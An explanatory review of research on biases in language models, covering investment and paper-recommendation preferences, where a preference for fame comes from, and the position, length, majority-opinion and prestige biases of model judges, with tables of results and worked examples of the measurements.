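Investment advice is a closer parallel to betting at even odds, because a researcher can give a model equally strong reasons to buy and to sell. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did this for 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500 share index for five years. For each company, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented equal numbers of reasons to buy and to sell, each predicting a 5% rise or fall in the share price respectively. Six other models then chose to buy or sell ten times per company, with the reasons in random order.

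The researchers report that most models prefer large companies. Their preference score is the gap between the numbers of buy and sell decisions, divided by ten, with the sign removed:

preference = |buys − sells| / 10

A model that decides to buy nine times and sell once scores 0.8, as does a model that buys once and sells nine times. The score therefore measures how one-sided a model's decisions are, not whether they favor buying or selling. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest, so its decisions about large companies were more consistent, but it could have been consistently selling many of them.

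Random decisions would score about 0.25 on average. GPT-4.1 scored between 0.40 and 0.43 for all four size groups, so company size made little difference to its score. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups was statistically significant for four of the six models, but choosing the groups by their scores makes chance differences look more significant than they are. For Llama 4 Scout, these were the second and third size groups, not the largest and smallest companies.

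Lee and colleagues suggest that training text contains more about large companies, which would give models firmer opinions about them. The score is consistent with this, since a firm opinion can be favorable or unfavorable. Counting the buy decisions in each size group would show whether models favor large companies. But every company in the study is prominent, so even that count would be weak evidence about obscure ones.

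The same study tested whether models favor shares that have recently risen. Momentum investors buy rising shares, while contrarian investors buy falling shares, expecting a recovery. When one side of the evidence used a momentum argument and the other a contrarian argument, all six models chose the contrarian side more often, and the difference was statistically significant for four. Each view supported buying and selling equally often, so a general preference for buying cannot explain the result. However, Gemini may have written better contrarian arguments.

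This contrarian lean is the opposite of what one would expect if models simply favored recent winners. It was also hard to change. Most models changed their decision less than 60% of the time when the evidence against their preferred view predicted a 15% price change and the evidence for it predicted only 5%.

### Prestige in paper recommendations

In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested whether prestige influences which research papers models recommend. For each of 250 computer science questions, eight models each chose one of ten papers. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, journal or conference, citation count, and authors with their institutions and h-indexes. (A researcher with an h-index of 40 has written 40 papers with at least 40 citations each.) The researchers then swapped these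 credentials between high- and low-prestige papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged.

The swap changed 39.2% of the recommendations. Prestige did not cause all of these changes, because the models' choices sometimes vary randomly even when the input stays the same. In a second experiment, giving elite credentials to middling papers changed 21.7% of the recommendations. This figure includes random variation too, so it is a rough upper limit on that variation. At least 17 or so of the 39 percentage points therefore reflect the larger effect of the swap.

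The overall shares show the direction of the changes more clearly. The most prestigious papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of the recommendations with their own credentials, but only 32.5% after the swap. Random variation between runs would not produce such a steady loss. The least prestigious papers rose from 11.8% to 20.2% when they carried better credentials.

Adding prestige to middling papers had a much smaller effect. As a group, these papers rose from 20.8% of recommendations to 22.8%, which is evidence of a weak pull toward prestige. Models chose the papers with added prestige 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% for a random choice, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. The comparison with chance is less informative because models rarely chose middling papers to begin with. The swap may have had a larger effect because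 it also took credentials away from the strongest candidates.

Relying on prestige can be reasonable, since a respected conference has reviewed the work and an abstract cannot show whether the results are sound. But the models' instructions were to find the paper that best addressed the question. A stronger instruction to judge only the abstract reduced the share of changed recommendations from 44.2% to 31.4%. Mentions of prestige in the models' explanations fell much further, from 31.6% to 7.6%, so an explanation that omits prestige is weak evidence that prestige did not affect the recommendation. Model judges also respond to prestige labels on the answers they grade.

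### Where a preference for fame could come from

The most direct explanation is that models know famous names better because those names appear more often in their training text. Researchers usually cannot check this because companies keep that text private, but OLMo's is public. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products appeared in Dolma, the 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of OLMo's training text. They also asked two OLMo models which of two names was more popular.

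The models' rankings correlated with the counts at 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger. These figures were higher because the sample contained only the most and least frequent names of each type. Among the frequent names alone, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.51, and among the rare ones they were 0.28 and 0.31. For rare names, the counts matched the models' judgments better than they matched Wikipedia page views.

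This is good evidence that a model's judgments of fame reflect its training text. It doesn't show that repetition makes a model choose a name when the question is about something else, such as quality or length. To test that, researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same text, except with some mentions of one brand replaced by another in the second copy's training text, and compare their recommendations.

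Another explanation is that relying on fame usually works. Mount Everest is famous because it is the highest mountain, and a city that people write about a lot is likely to be large. Lehmann and colleagues confirmed that fame and size often went together in their data before they balanced the sample. They also found that models, especially larger ones, relied more on cues such as fame when their own numerical estimates were inaccurate or changed with the wording of the question. This pattern fits a useful rule of thumb, but it is only a correlation because the researchers did not change what the models knew.

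A third explanation is preference training, in which a model learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers. Human raters tend to prefer familiar text, a tendency called typicality bias. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), which reviews this research, their ratings push models toward a narrow range of safe answers. The review also describes work that found that preference training reduced variety, while an earlier stage that teaches models to follow instructions preserved it.

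*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made a model's own writing more predictable but barely changed its preference for predictable writing when it judged other texts. A model may therefore write typical answers without favoring them as a judge, so a lack of variety in its answers does not by itself show that it prefers famous options.

Parikh compared three open models before and after preference training and found that it shifted their choices away from the most obvious brand. Each model chose between the brand that most models name first and the one they usually pick. Preference training raised the share of the usual pick by 11 to 24 percentage points. It also tended to favor brands that the original model found less obvious, although this correlation was weak (−0.14 to −0.23). The change extended beyond brands. When one of the models chose a sauce, the probability of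 ketchup fell from 72% before any post-training to 6% after preference training, while that of pesto rose from 5% to 67%.

The models did not learn these choices from examples. In 260,000 pairs of training answers for one model, the preferred answer recommended the favored brand only three times. Parikh suspects that the preference comes from the language models that now rate many of the training answers. The evidence is limited to Tulu 3, whose training answers were rated by GPT-4o. Where Tulu favored a different brand from GPT-4o before preference training, the training moved its choices toward GPT-4o's by 8 percentage points (90% interval 2 to 14).

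## How model judges respond to position, majority opinion and prestige

Developers use model judges to compare systems, select training data and reward other models during training. In pairwise judging, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. Researchers test such a judge for bias by changing a detail that does not affect the quality of the answers and counting how many verdicts change.

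### The swap test

A swap test presents the same two answers to the judge twice, in opposite orders. The verdict is consistent if the judge picks the same answer both times. If it instead picks the same position both times, it has chosen a different answer each time, and one of those choices must be wrong unless the answers are equally good.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders. It picks the same answer both times in 70 pairs, so its consistency is 70%. In 24 pairs it picks the answer in the first slot both times, and in 6 it picks the answer in the second slot both times. The answer in the first slot wins once in each of the 70 consistent pairs and twice in each of the 24, for a total of 118 of the 200 judgments, or 59%.

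Both figures are necessary. If the 30 flips had split evenly, 15 to each slot, consistency would still be 70%, but the first slot would win exactly half of the judgments. That judge would be unreliable on 30 pairs but favor neither slot. A split of 24 to 6 would rarely occur by chance, since it is more than three standard deviations from an even one.

Position bias does most harm when one system always appears in the same slot. Suppose two equally good systems split the 70 stable verdicts evenly. If an evaluator always shows system X first and asks the judge only once per comparison, X wins 35 of the stable verdicts and 24 of the other 30. It then has 59 wins out of 100 and looks clearly better. Randomizing the order removes this advantage on average, but 30 of the verdicts still depend on which order was drawn.

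Some judges also change their verdict when given the same prompt again. To isolate the effect of order, a researcher can send each prompt twice without changes, measure how often the verdicts differ, and subtract that rate from the rate found when the order is reversed.

### Position bias from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues described three biases in models that judged chat assistants: favoring an answer for its position, for its length, or because the judge wrote it. Early studies mostly found that judges favored the first answer. Zheng's group also found that judges and people disagreed most when the two answers were similar in quality, and that people also disagreed with one another about those pairs.

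In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran the same tests on older and newer judges in October 2026. For the swap test they used 439 pairs from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases. CALM always puts the better answer first, so they shuffled the order to keep a judge that favors the first answer from looking accurate.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by a swap | Changed by a repetition | Difference (points) |
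|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 4% | 37 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 26% | 5% | 21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 9% | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 9% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7% | 4% | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5% | 2% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% | 3% | 1 |

By this measure, position bias has almost disappeared from the strongest recent judges. It remains in typed decision models, a new kind of model that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. These models cost far less than ordinary judges, but in the eight tested, swapping the answers changed 8 to 24 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the comparison in the same order did. Every judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore the order.

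Other studies from 2026 found much more position bias in ordinary judges. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts an average of 31% of the time when the order of the answers was swapped, and the most consistent judge did so 24% of the time. These figures include changes between a win and a tie, which a judge that must pick a winner cannot make.

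Ability explains part of the variation between judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports flip rates of 32% for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 12% to 15% for several versions of the much stronger MiniMax. Across eight judges, accuracy and flip rate correlated at −0.96, though on only one dataset.

The favored slot can change with the task and the layout of the prompt. GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). But when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second slot in both orders 273 times and the first slot in both orders only 27 times. On the same summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders 794 times and the first slot once.

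Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found one reason for such reversals. They had four judges compare summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles, with the article placed either before or after the two summaries. When the summaries were swapped, the judges changed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, these changes more often favored the slot next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second slot for 1%. With the article last, it chose the first slot in both orders for 7% and the second for 26%. If only one layout had been tested, this could easily have been mistaken for a fixed preference for the first or second slot.

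### Answer length

Length can also sway a judge. In the summary study, the longer of two first drafts won 74% of the decided comparisons. Zarei and colleagues then had the models revise each summary until it was about a tenth as long as its article. The average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary won only 57% of the time.

Part of the original preference for longer summaries may have been reasonable, because a longer summary can include more of the article. Lukassen and colleagues tested the effect of length alone by padding answers with redundant phrases. Padding the better answer lowered the typical accuracy of the five 2026 judges from 97% to 85%, so these judges penalized padding. The same change raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 86% to 95%.

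Zarei and colleagues ran the swap test only on summaries of equal length, so they could not tell whether removing the length difference had increased the effect of position. Lukassen and colleagues found that the relative length of the answers had no detectable effect on how often verdicts flipped in the typed decision models they tested.

### Why flips gather among near-equal answers

Suppose a judge scores two answers and then adds half a point to whichever comes first. If the original scores are 8 and 6, the better answer wins in both orders. If they are 7.2 and 7.0, whichever answer comes first wins, by 7.7 to 7.0 in one order and 7.5 to 7.2 in the other. The bias changes the winner only when the original scores differ by less than half a point. Similarly, a known brand name broke ties between otherwise equal products.

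Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, offer a different explanation based on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every text a strength θ and sets the chance that text i beats text j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

When the strengths differ by 0.1, the stronger text wins 52.5% of the time, so two independent verdicts on the pair disagree half the time. When they differ by 3, the stronger text wins 95% of the time, and two verdicts disagree 9% of the time. In this account, flipped verdicts on close pairs are ordinary noise that largely averages out in a ranking.

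To test this, Brocai and Becker had six judges compare school texts for ease of reading and student essays for quality. Human ratings supplied the true gap between any two texts. The table gives each judge's consistency on the school texts, then the share of its flips that went to the first slot in each collection:

| Judge | Consistency, closest quarter of pairs | Consistency, furthest quarter | Flips to first slot, school texts | Flips to first slot, essays |
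|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 61% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 97% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 89% | 2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 89% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 99% | 86% |

Every judge was more consistent when the texts were further apart. But noise alone would split the flips about equally between the slots, and for most of these judges nearly all the flips favored one slot. A constant bias toward one slot fits the data better, although which slot it favors depends on the task.

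Flips on close pairs have little effect on a ranking of many texts. Gemma-3-4B gave consistent verdicts on only 22% of school-text pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet their rankings agreed with the human one almost equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, consistency on the pairs furthest apart correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90. The correlation for overall consistency was 0.56 and not statistically significant. This reasoning doesn't apply when each verdict counts, such as when deciding which of two answers to reward in training.

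The summary study seems to contradict this pattern, but it is a weak test. The pairs on which judges flipped were barely more similar than the others, with an average text similarity of 0.876 versus 0.868, where identical texts score 1. Similar wording is a poor measure of similar quality, since two summaries can be worded almost identically even if one contains an error. All the summaries were also close to paraphrases of each other, so there was little variation to detect.

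A judge's confidence is a more direct measure of how easily its verdict changes with the order of the options. Lukassen and colleagues cite a study of the typed decision model Jev in which reversing the order flipped 46% of verdicts given with a probability below 60%, but only 3 of the 1,293 given with a probability of 90% or more.

### What judging in both orders repairs

If a judge gives probabilities, averaging them over the two orders cancels its preference for a slot. For example, if a judge gives an answer a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 55%. The judge would have given that probability in either order without a 15-point preference for the first slot. If the judge gives only verdicts, the usual method counts a pair as a tie when the verdict changes with the order. In the example of 100 pairs, 30 would become ties and each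 slot would win half of the remaining judgments.

This makes comparisons between systems fairer but adds little information about individual pairs. When Lukassen and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the eight typed decision models, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, and only the largest gain was clearly more than chance. A small gain is expected because the better answer came first in half of the items, so a judge that always picks the first answer when it cannot decide is right about half the time, as it would be if it tossed a coin.

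Averaging over both orders also doesn't remove any bias that stays with an answer when its position changes. A judge that favors long answers or answers with a famous name attached will favor them in both orders, so the swap test will count its verdict as consistent.

### Ties, written analysis and juries

Zarei and colleagues added "Equal" as a third option for judges that cannot tell two answers apart, but adding it alone often made verdicts less consistent. The share of pairs whose verdicts differed between the two orders, including those called equal in only one order, rose in six of eight settings. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1's disagreement rose from 53% to 70%, even though it almost never chose "Equal".

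They also had judges compare the summaries on four criteria, such as informativeness and fluency, after writing an analysis of each. Combining this analysis with the "Equal" option cut disagreement by 44% to 65%, compared with judging the same criteria without either, but that baseline was poor. With the article last, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement fell from 82% to 36%, but it was only 46% when the model was simply asked for the better summary. With the article first, the simple request produced less disagreement than the combination (28% against 36%). In the other seven settings, the combination produced less.

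Most of the remaining agreements were ties. With both changes in place, judges rated 51% to 67% of comparisons "Equal" in both orders and picked the same winner both times in only 9% to 29%. This is an improvement if the summaries were equally good. The study had no human ratings, so it cannot show whether the ties reflected uncertainty or a failure to detect differences that a person would see.

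*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that having several judges vote added little because their errors were correlated, which is also the weakness of combining World Cup forecasts. By the paper's formula, a majority vote of three judges who are each right 70% of the time is right 78% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 71% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

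Judges that score one answer at a time have no first or second answer to favor, but order can still affect their scores. These judges often choose a grade from a list of descriptions, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a description's position in the list influenced the grade. The effect appeared across six judges and four datasets, and its direction depended on the model. The paper's remedy is to vary the order so that each grade appears equally often in every position.

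### Labels on unchanged answers

To test the effects of majority opinion and prestige, researchers keep the answers the same and add a sentence about them, such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better". CoBBLEr (2024), an early benchmark of this kind, tested six biases, including bandwagon bias, and found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons. That figure pools all six biases, so it does not isolate the effect of a claimed majority.

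Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested labels for the author and date of an answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judged 100 pairs of explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. In one run, the first text had the more favorable label and the second text the less favorable one. In another run, the labels changed places. The table shows how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first text when it had the more favorable label:

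| Labels | Texts | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | Explanations | 30 | 16 |
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 16 | 4 |
| Human expert or unknown source | Explanations | 18 | not reported |
| Human or unknown source | Explanations | 7 | 3 |
| Human or unknown source | Stories | 14 | 6 |
| Human or language model | Explanations | 4 | 6 |
| Human or language model | Stories | 16 | 22 |

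Each figure measures the effect of swapping the two labels, so a single placement has about half that effect. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 62% of the time when it was labeled "expert" and the second "unknown", and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. The difference is 18 points, which puts each placement nine points from the midpoint of 53%.

The smallest effects could be due to chance. A gap of four points may come from only four changed verdicts, and four changes would all go in the same direction by luck one time in eight. The larger effects are less likely to be chance. The judges' written reasons never mentioned a label and instead cited qualities such as clarity, so these explanations are as unreliable as those for the paper recommendations.

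People also respond to claims about who wrote a text, but less strongly than AI models do. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and AI models judged how well passages matched a literary style. Switching the labels "human" and "AI" shifted people's choices toward the text labeled human by 13.7 percentage points and AI models' choices by 34.3 points. Calling the machine author "an award-winning AI" did not remove the effect.

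This preference for human authors does not rule out self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges gave selections labeled as their own an average score of about 4.9, and selections of matched quality labeled as another's about 4.5. The selections' real source made almost no difference.

*Prestige over merit* (2025) found a similar effect for institutional prestige. It simulated peer review with language models as editors and reviewers, and assigned author identities to manuscripts at random. Papers attributed to less prestigious institutions received lower quality scores in every field. This agrees with earlier evidence that models more often recommend papers by authors with elite credentials.

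### When judges resist or penalize a label

Lukassen and colleagues tested three kinds of label on the same judges. One was a claim that 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of people preferred the worse answer. Another gave the worse answer the name of a strong current model and the better answer the name of an old, weak one. The third was an invented citation. These are the numbers of verdicts changed per 100, beyond those that changed on repetition:

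| Judge | Majority prefers the worse answer | Strong model's name on the worse answer | Invented citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 2 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 2 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 1 | 29 |
| Clef (typed decision model) | 27 | 5 | 34 |
| Tev1 (typed decision model) | 4 | 21 | 23 |

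Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only if the data show that it changes more than five verdicts per 100. By that rule, neither a claimed majority nor a model's name biased any of the five 2026 judges that answer in text. Small effects remained, and the range for Claude Sonnet 5.5's response to a claimed majority is four to nine verdicts per 100. In one printed example, Sonnet rejected the majority claim, writing that popularity is not a measure of accuracy.

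Typed decision models were easier to sway. A claimed majority changed more than four times as many verdicts from Clef as from Qwen3.8-27B, the model Clef is built on. The cause could be Clef's extra training, the lack of a written explanation or the format of the request, but the experiment did not separate these. All eight typed models followed a claimed 90% majority more than a claimed 60% one.

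GPT-3.5 Turbo favored answers with an invented citation, but all the newer judges in the table penalized them. Adding a citation to the better answer lowered the typical accuracy of the 2026 judges from 67% to 31%, while adding one to the worse answer raised it to 89%. A test that added citations only to worse answers would therefore have overstated these judges' accuracy.

Rejecting such a citation may be sensible. One describes a 1994 interview in which Nelson Mandela discusses why the last step in a bird's development is leaving the nest, and a reader could reasonably trust an answer less after seeing it. Whether the judges would also penalize real, relevant sources remains untested.

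In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite answers to include one of 11 features, such as appeals to popular opinion or famous sources. Six judges then scored each answer on its own from 1 to 10. Penalties again outnumbered rewards, as almost every feature lowered the average score. An incorrect or irrelevant reference reduced GPT-4o's average from 9.12 to 3.94, while extra length reduced it only to 8.78.

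Gao and colleagues interpret the penalties as robustness, but their design made rewards hard to detect. They chose the 50 questions whose clean answers had scored highest, which left less than one point of room for improvement. The large penalty is also puzzling, because they kept a rewritten answer only if a GPT-4o judge had given it at least 9. The later scoring may have used a different prompt, or the judge may have been inconsistent. An answer with a false reference is also worse, so a lower score is not evidence of bias.

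In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) looked for biases that nobody had listed in advance. They had a larger model rewrite the wrong answer in each pair to appeal to a suspected bias, such as a preference for novelty. Across seven small open judges, the average error rate rose from 42.5% to 49.4%. Some increase was inevitable, because they kept only biases that raised a judge's error rate on this same benchmark. The result shows that wording can mislead small judges, but it does not measure how they respond to a majority or a famous name.

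### What happens inside the network

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, compared a claimed majority with six other cues and then looked for their traces inside the judge. Seven judges scored answers to 4,500 questions from 1 to 10. Each answer also appeared with a favorable and an unfavorable version of each cue. For the majority cue, the favorable note reported that about nine in ten reviewers had found the answer helpful, and the unfavorable note that a similar share had found it unhelpful. These are the average changes in score for Llama-3.1-8B:

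| Cue | Favorable version | Unfavorable version |
|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Author's social group | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Citations | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Length | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Claim of careful revision | +0.78 | −0.57 |
| Name of a strong or weak model | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |

The unfavorable majority opinion had the largest effect of any cue, about four times that of a weak model's name. Praise from a majority also lowered scores, so this judge did not simply adopt the majority's opinion. It may have treated the note as an attempt to influence it, or as irrelevant text in the answer. All seven judges penalized unfavorable cues more than they rewarded favorable ones, with average penalties ranging from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B.

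Each layer of a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Xu and colleagues recorded these states in three open models for the same answer with and without a cue, then subtracted one from the other. When a cue had changed the score by at least two points, the differences tended to point in a similar direction, though different kinds of cue had partly different directions.

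To test whether these directions affected the score, the researchers changed the hidden state during judging. For a state h, a direction v and a strength α, the altered state is

h′ = h + αv

Adding the direction for an unfavorable cue to an answer with no cue lowered its score, as the cue itself would have. Subtracting the direction from an answer with the cue returned the score to near normal. A random direction of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different cue had a larger effect than a random one but less than half that of the correct direction, so the cues seem to share part of their influence on the score.

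This is good evidence that the directions can control a judge's scores. It doesn't show that the judge normally relies only on these directions, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not test whether the intervention changed the winner in pairwise judging. Lowering both answers' scores by one point, for example, would leave the verdict unchanged. An experiment could settle this by adding a majority claim to one answer, subtracting the direction associated with that claim and checking whether the original winner returns.

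A simple formula based on these directions in the hidden states also predicted which cues would lower an answer's score by at least one point. On three benchmarks not used to fit it, the formula ranked a penalized case above an unpenalized one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text. The formula requires access to the hidden states, which companies that sell judges as a service do not normally provide.

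### When majority opinion is real evidence

A judge that responds to a label is not necessarily making a mistake. If many people have compared two answers independently, their preference is a clue to which is better. Suppose a judge's own reading gives answer A a 60% chance of being better, and past votes of this kind have backed the better answer 70% of the time. If the vote now favors B, and the voters' mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, the odds on A are

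(60/40) × (30/70) = 0.64

which is a probability of 39%. The judge should switch to B. If its own reading had given A 90%, the same calculation would leave A at 79%, and it should keep its verdict.

A rational judge would change mainly its close calls, as the typed decision models did. Across most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the cues flipped 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 60% and 3% of those given with more than 90%. This pattern is consistent with either sensible use of evidence or bias, because an uninformative cue would also change close calls most.

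They differ in how reliable the label is. In most of these experiments, the labels carried no information. Marioriyad and colleagues gave the same label to the first text in every pair, whatever its quality. Lukassen and colleagues always claimed that the majority preferred the worse answer, so following their label could only do harm. A single prompt does not show whether its label is reliable, and outside an experiment, a reported majority might deserve some weight. The results measure how easily a false label can mislead a judge, which matters when someone has a reason to invent one, but not how well a judge uses true labels.

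The date labels are a partial exception. An explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date than one from 2025, but a story's age has little bearing on its quality. Both judges in *The Silent Judge* responded more to dates on explanations than on stories, which is consistent with treating the date as evidence. However, GPT-4o's 16-point response to dates on stories is hard to justify on those grounds.

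A better test would vary how reliable the reported majority is. The majority would back the better answer 80% of the time in one set of pairs and 50% in another, and the judge would learn each rate from examples before judging. A judge that uses majority opinion as evidence should follow it in the first set and ignore it in the second. If the majority swayed the judge equally in both sets, that would indicate a bandwagon bias.

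Even accurate labels can be a problem if the judge's verdict is meant to be independent. An evaluator who shows the judge the vote and then averages the verdict with that vote counts the vote twice. It is safer to remove names, votes and credentials from the judge's prompt and combine the verdict with the vote afterward, as in the calculation above. The evaluator can then weight the vote by how accurate past votes were.
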